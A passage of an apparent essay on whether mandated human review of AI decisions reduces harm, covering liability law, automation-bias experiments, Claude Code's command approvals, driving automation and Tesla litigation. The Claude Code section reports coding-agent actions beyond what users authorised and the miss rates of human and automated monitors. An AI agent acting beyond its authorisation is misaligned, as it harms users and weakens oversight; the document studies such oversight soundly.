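- adding friction, to slow automated decisions down;
- keeping a human job in existence, as a "warm body";
- acting as an interface between the system and the people it affects.

Correction and resilience reduce harm directly, and friction can reduce it by giving people time to notice a problem. The accountability role reduces harm only if it makes somebody more careful. The dignity role can be valuable without preventing errors, since someone who is losing a benefit may want another person to hear her case. A reviewer with 30 seconds per file might serve as proof that somebody looked, but she can't do much to correct errors or hear people's cases.

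Experiments give some support to Elish's concern. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control of the car, and one was supposed to step in if the other made a mistake. When only one erred, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both erred, as happens when an overseer misses an AI's mistake, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore react too mildly to faults in automated cars.

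People do not always favour the machine, though. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions with 200 people each. Participants blamed AI systems about as much as humans who did the same task, but assigned humans more responsibility for carrying out the task and for future conduct. Both studies used short written scenarios, without the lawyers and technical evidence a real jury would hear.

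### Employers

A reviewer who takes the blame seldom pays all the damages. Under the rule American courts call *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for harmful acts that employees commit within the scope of their work. Mukherjee and Chang describe it as one of the ways courts learned to hold corporations responsible for what individuals do. The employer can in principle recover the money from the employee. In the 1957 British case *Lister v Romford Ice*, an insurer recovered damages from a lorry driver who had run over his own father. British insurers then agreed not to pursue employees in such cases unless the employee had colluded or wilfully misbehaved.

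In the cost example, employer liability cuts the total cost from €10.20 to €6. Suppose again that the reviewer's approval frees the AI firm from liability, but she now works for a user that must pay for her mistakes and can afford to. The user then checks properly but the firm does not test, as under simple user liability.

An employer is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, so a company that uses an AI system may reduce its liability by outsourcing the review. Even when the reviewer is an employee, the employer is usually liable for her actions only if she did something wrong. If she has 30 seconds per file and does everything a reasonable person could do in that time, she is not negligent, and her employer is not liable for her actions. The victim then has to show that the employer itself was negligent in setting the caseload, which requires evidence from inside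 the organisation.

American civil rights suits, such as the one Angela Lipps brought in Fargo, follow a different rule. Since *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city has been liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, so plaintiffs often sue individual officers as well. But officers rarely pay. Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, studied 44 of the largest US police jurisdictions from 2006 to 2011 and found that officers paid 0.02 percent of the more than $730 million that plaintiffs received, and their employers paid nearly all the rest.

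### When misplaced blame reduces care

Blaming the wrong person is unfair to them, but the law can still encourage the right precautions if the cost eventually reaches the party that could have prevented the harm. If a court blames a detective and the city pays, the city has a reason to forbid arrests based on an AI match alone. If buyers can see how accurate an AI system is, those who have to pay for its errors will demand a better one.

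Misplaced blame reduces care when it spares a party that had an easy way to prevent the harm and no reason besides liability to use it. The main example is an AI firm whose buyers can't see its testing. Misplaced blame can also reduce safety after an accident, because an inquiry that stops at the operator may leave the faulty design in place. If investigators at Three Mile Island had stopped at the operators' mistakes, other plants would have had less reason to change their control panels.

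Some of the blame falls on the reviewer rather than her employer. She can lose her job, licence or reputation, and prosecutors may charge her. These threats could make her review more carefully if she has the time and information to catch errors, but otherwise they mainly encourage her to protect herself.

Her decision then depends on which mistakes she is blamed for. In the example from the first section, a missed error cost €5,000 and a wrongful override cost €1,000, so she should override any output she thinks has more than a one in six chance of being wrong. If her manager blames her equally for both kinds of mistake, she will override only when she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. She will approve an output she thinks has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, even though the expected cost is €2,000 for approving it and €600 for overriding it. If her manager blames her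 only for missed errors, she will override far too often. Raising both penalties in proportion would not fix either problem, because her decision depends on the ratio between them.

Blame also discourages people from reporting mistakes. A reviewer who notices that she approved a bad output may help other users by warning the AI firm, but she would be reporting herself. Her employer faces a similar choice, since an audit of its reviewers could produce evidence for a lawsuit. Mukherjee and Chang cite the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, who argues in her work on corporate crime that a firm's liability should depend on how much it invests in monitoring and policing itself. For AI oversight, this could mean lower penalties for an employer that tests its reviewers with known errors and reports the results, while victims still receive full compensation.

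## What human reviewers catch in experiments

Whoever is liable, a mandate buys safety only if review reduces harm by more than it costs, and that depends on how good the reviewers are. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer has a catch rate of c and wrongly reverses a share w of the correct outputs. A missed error does harm H, a wrongful override does harm H′, and each review costs k. Review is then worth having if

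e·c·H − (1 − e)·w·H′ > k

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1 percent of them wrong. Each error does $5,000 of harm, and each review costs $4. Reviewing every decision costs $40,000, and the 100 errors would do $500,000 of harm. If the reviewer never reverses a correct output, review saves more than it costs once she catches more than 8 percent of the errors. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1 percent, there are only ten errors to catch, and she has to catch more than 80 percent of them to justify the same $40,000.

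Wrongful overrides matter even more. If the reviewer reverses just 0.5 percent of the correct outputs, she makes about 50 wrongful overrides, which cost about $247,500 at $5,000 each.

| AI's error rate | Correct outputs wrongly reversed | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 8% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 57.5% |
| 0.1% | None | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | Impossible |

In the last row, the overrides do about $250,000 of harm and the AI's errors only $50,000, so even a reviewer who caught every error would make things worse. The result depends on how much harm each wrongful override does. If it is $1,000 instead of $5,000, the 57.5 percent in the second row falls to about 18 percent. The severity of the AI's errors also matters, because a reviewer who misses trivial mistakes but stops the rare disaster prevents more harm than her catch rate suggests.

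### Approving a coding agent's commands

The most direct recent measurement of a catch rate comes from software. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. It used to ask users by default to approve its commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports what happened when 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and one of these requests showed a clearly dangerous command. (The command never actually ran.)

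Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. An AI model used as an automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. In the example with a 1 percent error rate and no wrongful overrides, a reviewer with this decline would be worth her cost early in the session but not later.

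These testers would have added little to the automated check. It let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of those, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a command that deleted something would not have hurt them. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about dangerous commands. A developer whose own files were at risk might look harder. In ordinary use, though, people reject only 3 percent of permission requests, compared with 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Most commands are harmless, so a 3 percent rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness, and a user may reject a plan because she wants something else. Still, the contrast suggests that the same people can be much more critical when they get a few substantial questions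 instead of many small ones.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It sells Claude Code, and it published the study to explain why it was replacing users' approvals with its own automated check, which lets the agent work longer without interruption. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which mode to work in.

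The experiment's results do not include how often the testers or the automated check blocked harmless commands, which is the other half of the break-even condition. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put that rate at 0.4 percent for the automated check, based on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents. The check also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic warned in the post that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommends such review. Its experiment suggests that most users were not reviewing carefully.

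### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the surgeon model, a user checks less as the AI gets better. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, and the recruiters had to judge applicants on those skills alone, so each application had a correct answer.

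Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always, and they knew roughly how accurate their AI was. All could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice. The estimates below cover the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
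|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | – | 20 |
| 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent about 50 percent longer on each application than those with the 85 percent AI. This supports the idea that people relax when the AI is good. Dell'Acqua also concludes that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, but the evidence for that is much weaker. The difference between 75 and 74 percent could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference is larger on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident the recruiters were, but its statistical significance is only borderline (p of 0.05 or 0.06).

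Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same table. The recruiters with the 85 percent AI would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, but they were right only 74 percent of the time. For every 100 applications, they reversed about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. On this view, they overrode the AI too often. The recruiters with the weaker AI spent an extra ten seconds per application and were about as accurate as the AI alone. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because the instructions described the two systems in slightly different words as well as with different numbers.

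Collins is right about accuracy. Even the recruiters with the perfect AI, who were told it was right more than 99 percent of the time, wrongly overrode it in 15 percent of cases. More effort would not have helped any of these groups much unless it also made them better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Experienced recruiters were more willing to override the AI, which helped them with the weakest system and hurt them with the perfect one.

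### Overseers and discrimination

EU legislators want human oversight to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether it does. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair.

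The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

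Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. They followed the two systems equally often, so the warning did not make them more sceptical of the discriminatory one. This is discouraging for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies on such awareness.

Yet these people often went against the AI's grades. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either system every time. They often departed from the AI to suit their own preferences, and Germans tended to prefer Germans while Italians tended to prefer Italians. They therefore let some of the AI's bias through and added some of their own.

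The experiment paid people for picking productive applicants, not for being fair, so it doesn't show what they would have done if they had been penalised for discriminating. But many real employers set similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that organisations need to monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions instead of relying on individual overseers.

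### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems these experiments covered, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, which is how most oversight mandates are supposed to work.

People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54 standard deviations.

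One of the underlying studies included two tasks on which the AI was right 73 percent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's help. In identifying birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, oversight works best where the AI is weakest relative to people, while organisations mostly want to adopt AI where it is strong. Green similarly complains that agencies buy a system because it outperforms their staff, then ask the staff to correct it.

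Later work is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears when only the experiments from 2022 and 2023 are counted. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the loss again in an almost entirely new set of studies, this time on generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but these comparisons cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

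Some experiments do find a gain. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. The paper attributes success partly to skill at questioning the AI and checking its answers rather than passively adopting them. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, so people had more to add. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of medical cases in which combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either alone because the two make different errors.

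These averages have a serious limitation for judging oversight mandates because accuracy counts every mistake equally. In the hotel example, suppose that out of 100 decisions the reviewers caught 9 of the AI's 27 errors and wrongly reversed 13 correct answers. Accuracy would fall from 73 to 69 percent. But if a missed error cost $5,000 and a wrongful reversal $1,000, the reviewers would still reduce harm by $32,000 before the cost of their time. They would make the system less accurate but safer, like the surgeon who cancelled more good operations than harmful ones.

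Another difference between experiments and practice, the AI's error rate, works against reviewers. They have plenty of errors to catch when an AI is wrong 27 percent of the time, but when it is wrong 1 percent of the time, there are 99 correct outputs they could mistakenly reverse for every error they could stop.

### Does accountability make people check?

The liability models assume that people check more when they have more to lose from an error. The few experiments that test this are often old, and most used simulated flying, where researchers first studied automation bias.

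*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students tracked a target on a screen while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced when they needed to respond. On six occasions the aid failed to announce a needed response. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six events on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed 3.92 of these on average, although they knew that the gauges were always right.

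The students with the aid guessed that it was about 81 percent reliable, when it was actually 94 percent reliable. So the overconfidence that Obidzinski and Oytana model cannot be the whole explanation, since people can doubt a machine and still not look at the gauge next to it. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid gave 89 correct responses, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can thus improve people's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching its failures.

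*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used a similar task to test whether it helps to make participants expect to justify their performance to someone else. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit. This is the best experimental support for the assumption in the liability models, but it also suggests that the benefit depends on what people are accountable for. Making a caseworker answer for how many files she closes is unlikely to have the same effect.

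The effect is less clear among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave experienced pilots airline-type cockpit tasks in *Automation bias* and found that accountability imposed by the researchers made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier paper from the same group, also emphasized whether people felt accountable. But careful pilots may be the ones who feel accountable, in which case a law that imposes accountability on everyone else would not make them more careful. Professional pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter can't add much.

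Offering reviewers money has not worked better so far. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them could win a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy. But an average participant could expect to gain only about 7.5 pence from it, so the result is weak evidence of how a doctor facing a lawsuit or an agency facing a large fine would behave.

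The effort of rejecting an output did matter. Participants marked fewer figures as wrong when they had to supply the correct ones. They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy hardly changed. An employer that requires a written explanation for every override, but not for approvals, may see the same shift towards approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes similar findings, in which people engaged more with the AI's output when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious.

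There is also indirect evidence that reviewers do better when they have a stake in the result. Of the 13 studies reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field, while most of the nine used online workers or tasks that meant little to the participants. The survey suggests that much of the bias in experiments comes from people who have no reason to review properly. But experts also know more, so it is unclear from these studies whether they cared more or were better at spotting mistakes.

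### Unwilling or unable

A reviewer's catch rate is roughly the share of outputs she actually examines multiplied by her chance of recognising an error in an output she examines. Liability can make her examine more outputs, but it does much less to help her recognise errors, because that depends on her knowledge and the information in front of her.

The coding testers mostly had the first problem. The command was clearly dangerous, and they did not forget how to recognize one between the first request and the fiftieth. Higher stakes or fewer requests might well have raised their catch rate. The recruiters with the 85 percent AI had the second problem. They overrode it about a quarter of the time, but often in the wrong cases.

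Beck and colleagues recorded both problems in the same people. Participants caught 82 percent of errors in which the AI had garbled a number, and about 77 percent of those in which it had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the accounting rules, they caught 31 percent. Since they caught 82 percent of the garbled numbers, they must have looked at about that share of the tables or more. Looking at every table would therefore have raised the 31 percent to about 38 percent at most, unless they had also studied the rules more closely. (The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so some of this may have been unwillingness too.)

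If reviewers caught at most 38 percent of errors, review would still be worth its cost in the example with a 1 percent error rate and no wrongful overrides. At a 0.1 percent error rate it could not be, however much the law made the reviewer pay for mistakes.

Participants who lacked the relevant knowledge also rejected correct figures. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21 percent of participants accepted it. Blaming such reviewers for missing errors but not for rejecting correct figures would probably lead them to reject even more of them.

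## Driving: cars that need a watching driver and cars that do not

The experiments above mostly used participants with little to lose from a mistake. A driver who supervises an automated car risks her own life, so driving is a good test of whether personal danger makes people watch.

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, but only two levels matter much here. In a car with *partial automation* (Level 2), the system steers and controls the speed while a person watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. The law treats that person as the driver, so they are both the user and the overseer. A *driverless* taxi (Level 4) drives within a set area and needs nobody at the wheel. The company that runs it is generally responsible for how it drives.

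### Crashes with partial automation

More than half of the new models on sale in the United States in 2023 offered partial automation, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund (IIHS, 2024). The institute's main study of whether such systems prevent crashes, *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), covers Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017.

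Cicchino used police-reported crashes from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 and estimated mileage from odometer readings. For the Nissans, she counted rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures, which partial automation could plausibly prevent. The important comparison was between cars with partial automation and cars that had only the emergency features that come with it, such as automatic braking. She adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

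Nissans with partial automation crashed less than those without it on interstates and similar highways, where drivers mostly use it. But Cicchino found an even larger difference on slow roads, where drivers seldom use it.

| Nissans with partial automation, compared with emergency features alone | Highways | Roads of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departures | 25% lower | 31% lower |

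The cars' advantage grew where the system is usually off, but it should have shrunk there if the system were preventing the crashes. Something else about these cars or their owners therefore probably explains at least part of the advantage. Headlights may be one factor, because Nissans with partial automation were more likely to have good ones, and their advantage in highway lane departures was largest in the dark.

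The highway result also looks too large for the system to have caused alone. In a trial of Volvos that Cicchino cites, drivers used partial automation for an average of 8 to 20 percent of their highway miles, depending on the version. If Nissan owners used the system for 20 percent of theirs, and those miles were as risky as the others, preventing every crash while it was on would cut highway crashes by only 20 percent.

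Still, the study does not prove the system is useless. Cicchino knew how far each group of cars travelled, but not on which roads. If buyers of partial automation do more of their driving on highways, their crash rate per mile will look too high there and too low on slow roads. That could produce the pattern in the table even if the system worked. The systems were also early versions. For the BMWs, she could study only lane departures, and the 11 percent difference on highways was not statistically significant.

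Other evidence also shows little clear safety benefit from partial automation. Insurance claims for the same cars showed no significant further benefit beyond that of automatic braking and adaptive cruise control, though the claims data did not separate highways from other roads. Cicchino also cites a study of General Motors cars that found no meaningful difference in crash risk. Tesla had reported a much lower crash rate with Autopilot on, but a reanalysis Cicchino cites found that the gap narrowed after adjusting for how much of that driving was on freeways.

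Automatic emergency braking did far better than partial automation and was associated with about half as many rear-end crashes among the Nissans. The difference in design may matter, because emergency braking assists someone who is already driving, while partial automation relies on the driver to supervise it.

### What drivers do while they supervise

Studies of drivers' behaviour suggest why the second arrangement is harder. Cicchino reviews research finding that drivers using partial automation do other things more often than when driving manually, and look away from the road more often and for longer. Fear of a crash evidently does not keep all of them attentive.

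Carmakers try to correct this with *driver monitoring*. A sensor in the steering wheel can check for the driver's hands, or a camera can follow her eyes, and the car warns her if she seems inattentive. In another IIHS study from 2024, 14 people used Autopilot in a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. The number of warnings that escalated because the driver had not responded fell by 64 percent between the first week and the last. But the drivers had largely learned to respond in time and then go back to what they were doing, so the warnings did not necessarily make them watch the road.

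A driver who holds the wheel only to satisfy a sensor is like a surgeon who checks the AI only to protect herself from liability. The driver can satisfy the sensor without watching the road, just as the surgeon can sign off without a real review. A camera comes closer to measuring attention, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

Monitoring gives the carmaker information that courts usually lack. The carmaker can record how often each driver ignores warnings and restrict the system for drivers who ignore them. Whether it has a reason to do so depends partly on who pays for the crashes.

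### Fleets without a driver

The best evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who worked for Waymo, compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo's later figures, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, showed about 90 percent fewer serious crashes.

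Waymo's driverless cars also had fewer liability insurance claims than human drivers, according to a study by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, they had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. Compared with newer human-driven cars, which often have automatic braking, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

Waymo employees helped produce all these figures, and human crash rates require estimation because people do not report every minor crash. But neither problem seems likely to account for a difference this large. Waymo's record shows that a car can be safe in ordinary city traffic without anyone in it who watches the road. (Waymo has remote staff who answer the cars' questions, but they do not supervise each car continuously.)

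Comparing these results with the Nissan study cannot show that cars are safer when the company is responsible. Waymo's cars have more sensors and far more capable software than a 2018 Nissan. They drive in areas the company has mapped, and professionals maintain them. The studies also made different comparisons. Cicchino compared similar cars with and without a feature, while Kusano and colleagues compared a new service with human driving in general, including driving by people who were drunk or tired.

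Cause and effect may also run in the other direction. A company will accept responsibility for every crash only when it believes its system rarely crashes. A company whose system still makes many mistakes has good reason to keep a driver in the seat.

Making a company responsible for its driverless cars does not guarantee good conduct, because it gives the company a reason to hide crashes as well as to prevent them. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had much the same responsibility for its cars as Waymo. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits and accused it of withholding information about the crash. Cruise later admitted to giving federal regulators a false report.

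### The safety driver in Tempe

Companies that test driverless cars often employ a safety driver to take over if the system fails. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, found several other ways the death could have been prevented. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. The company also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and had recently cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely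 checked the footage.

The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

In 2019 prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled confidentially with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

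Criminal law therefore made Vasquez a clear example of Elish's moral crumple zone, though she was also at fault. She failed to do a simple job, but Uber had given one person a long, monotonous task in which lapses are predictable, and had not used the cameras that would have revealed them.

Uber nevertheless made most of the obvious changes. It stopped testing for nine months, and when it resumed, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. The threat of prosecution cannot explain all of this, because Uber kept the new precautions after prosecutors had cleared it. It also faced a settlement, a suspension in Arizona, a federal investigation and terrible publicity, and we cannot tell how much each contributed. The company sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

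### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The person overseeing a partly automated car is a customer, and the carmaker can argue that the customer agreed to watch the road. Tesla used this defence successfully at a 2023 California trial over a fatal crash. It told the jury that the driver had drunk alcohol and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on, according to Fasken's *California jury finds that Tesla's Autopilot feature not responsible for fatal accident* (2023).

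The defence was less successful in Florida. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. With his foot on the accelerator, he went through a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

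McGee accepted that watching the road was his job and that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) also reports that Tesla let drivers switch on Autopilot's steering function anywhere from an interstate to the two-lane county road where McGee crashed. The owner's manual said the function was only for highways and limited-access roads. The order also reports that the car detected the SUV and a pedestrian but gave no audible warning of them and did not brake.

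Tesla also had evidence that McGee was a poor overseer, but did not significantly restrict his access to Autopilot. He had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. Each strikeout disabled Autopilot only until he shifted into park and back into drive. He had already received one on the trip that ended in the crash, and was one warning away from another.

Proving that Tesla's choices caused the crash was harder. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that one of them thought a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash, and that the judge left that question to the jury. Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters that the judge also held that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely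 responsible, especially as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

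### What a third of the fault costs

The jury estimated the total harm at about $129 million, and Tesla's $42.6 million is 33 percent of that. Under Florida law, a defendant generally pays only its own share of compensation, so McGee's fault reduced what Tesla owed the victims by two-thirds. Under Article 13 of the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer in the same position would owe them the full amount.

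Suppose a longer lockout would cost Tesla $50 per car and prevent $100 of expected harm. If Tesla expected to pay a third of that harm, the lockout would save it only $33, so Tesla would have no financial reason to add it. The punitive damages and the compensation together bring Tesla's bill to 188 percent of the harm. At that rate, the lockout would save Tesla $188, which is more than it costs.

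That would be too much if every victim sued and won. But if only about half did, Tesla's average payment would roughly match the harm its cars and their drivers caused together. This is a standard economic argument for punitive damages, but Florida law requires a justification based on how badly the defendant behaved.

Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge to eliminate or at least reduce the punitive damages. It argued that Florida law caps them at three times the compensation, and that the US Constitution caps them at the same amount as the compensation. The table shows what each argument would mean for the award if an appeal court accepted it and left the compensation unchanged.

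| Punitive damages | Tesla pays | Share of total harm |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million, as the jury decided | $243 million | 188% |
| Three times compensation | $170 million | 132% |
| Equal to compensation | $85 million | 66% |
| None | $43 million | 33% |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least apply the three-to-one cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation opposes any punitive damages against Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

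In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla warn that carmakers will abandon useful safety technology if they must pay when reckless drivers misuse it. The plaintiffs wanted limits on where Autopilot works, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane, but the groups say none of these safeguards was standard in 2019. Braking for hazards outside the lane could also make cars stop for no reason and cause other crashes.

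The argument about braking is reasonable, but the other two safeguards were already on the market. Since 2017, Cadillac had sold a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver's attention. The wider warning about lost safety technology is also less persuasive because Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, although she did not study Teslas.

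Drivers can override a system that is working properly. In a Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A carmaker that had to pay for every such crash would have a reason to limit the driver's power to override the car, but oversight mandates protect that power.

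### Did Tesla change its cars?

The verdict changed how Tesla handles lawsuits. Tesla had rejected a proposal to settle the Florida case for $60 million, according to Carrier Management (2025). Within weeks of losing, it settled two California cases over deaths in 2019 (Reuters, *Tesla settles two 2019 California autopilot crash lawsuits*, 2025).

Tesla settled more lawsuits in 2026. One was over the death of a pedestrian in Arizona, who was hit by a Tesla running Full Self-Driving, a more advanced system that also requires a watching driver, according to The Next Web's *Tesla settles a fatal Full Self-Driving crash lawsuit*. Another was over the death of a driver whose Model S hit a fire truck. The judge in that case had called the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading", according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*.

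These settlements make crashes more expensive for Tesla, but their terms are confidential. They also keep evidence about the system out of open court, where buyers could have learned from it and demanded a safer car.

There is much less evidence that the verdict changed the cars. The main change to Autopilot's monitoring came 20 months earlier, in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million vehicles after a federal investigation into crashes. A software update added more prominent warnings and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The suspension was close to the longer lockout the plaintiffs' expert wanted, but it came more than four years after McGee's crash. Lawsuits already under way may have influenced Tesla, but the regulator was the more direct cause.

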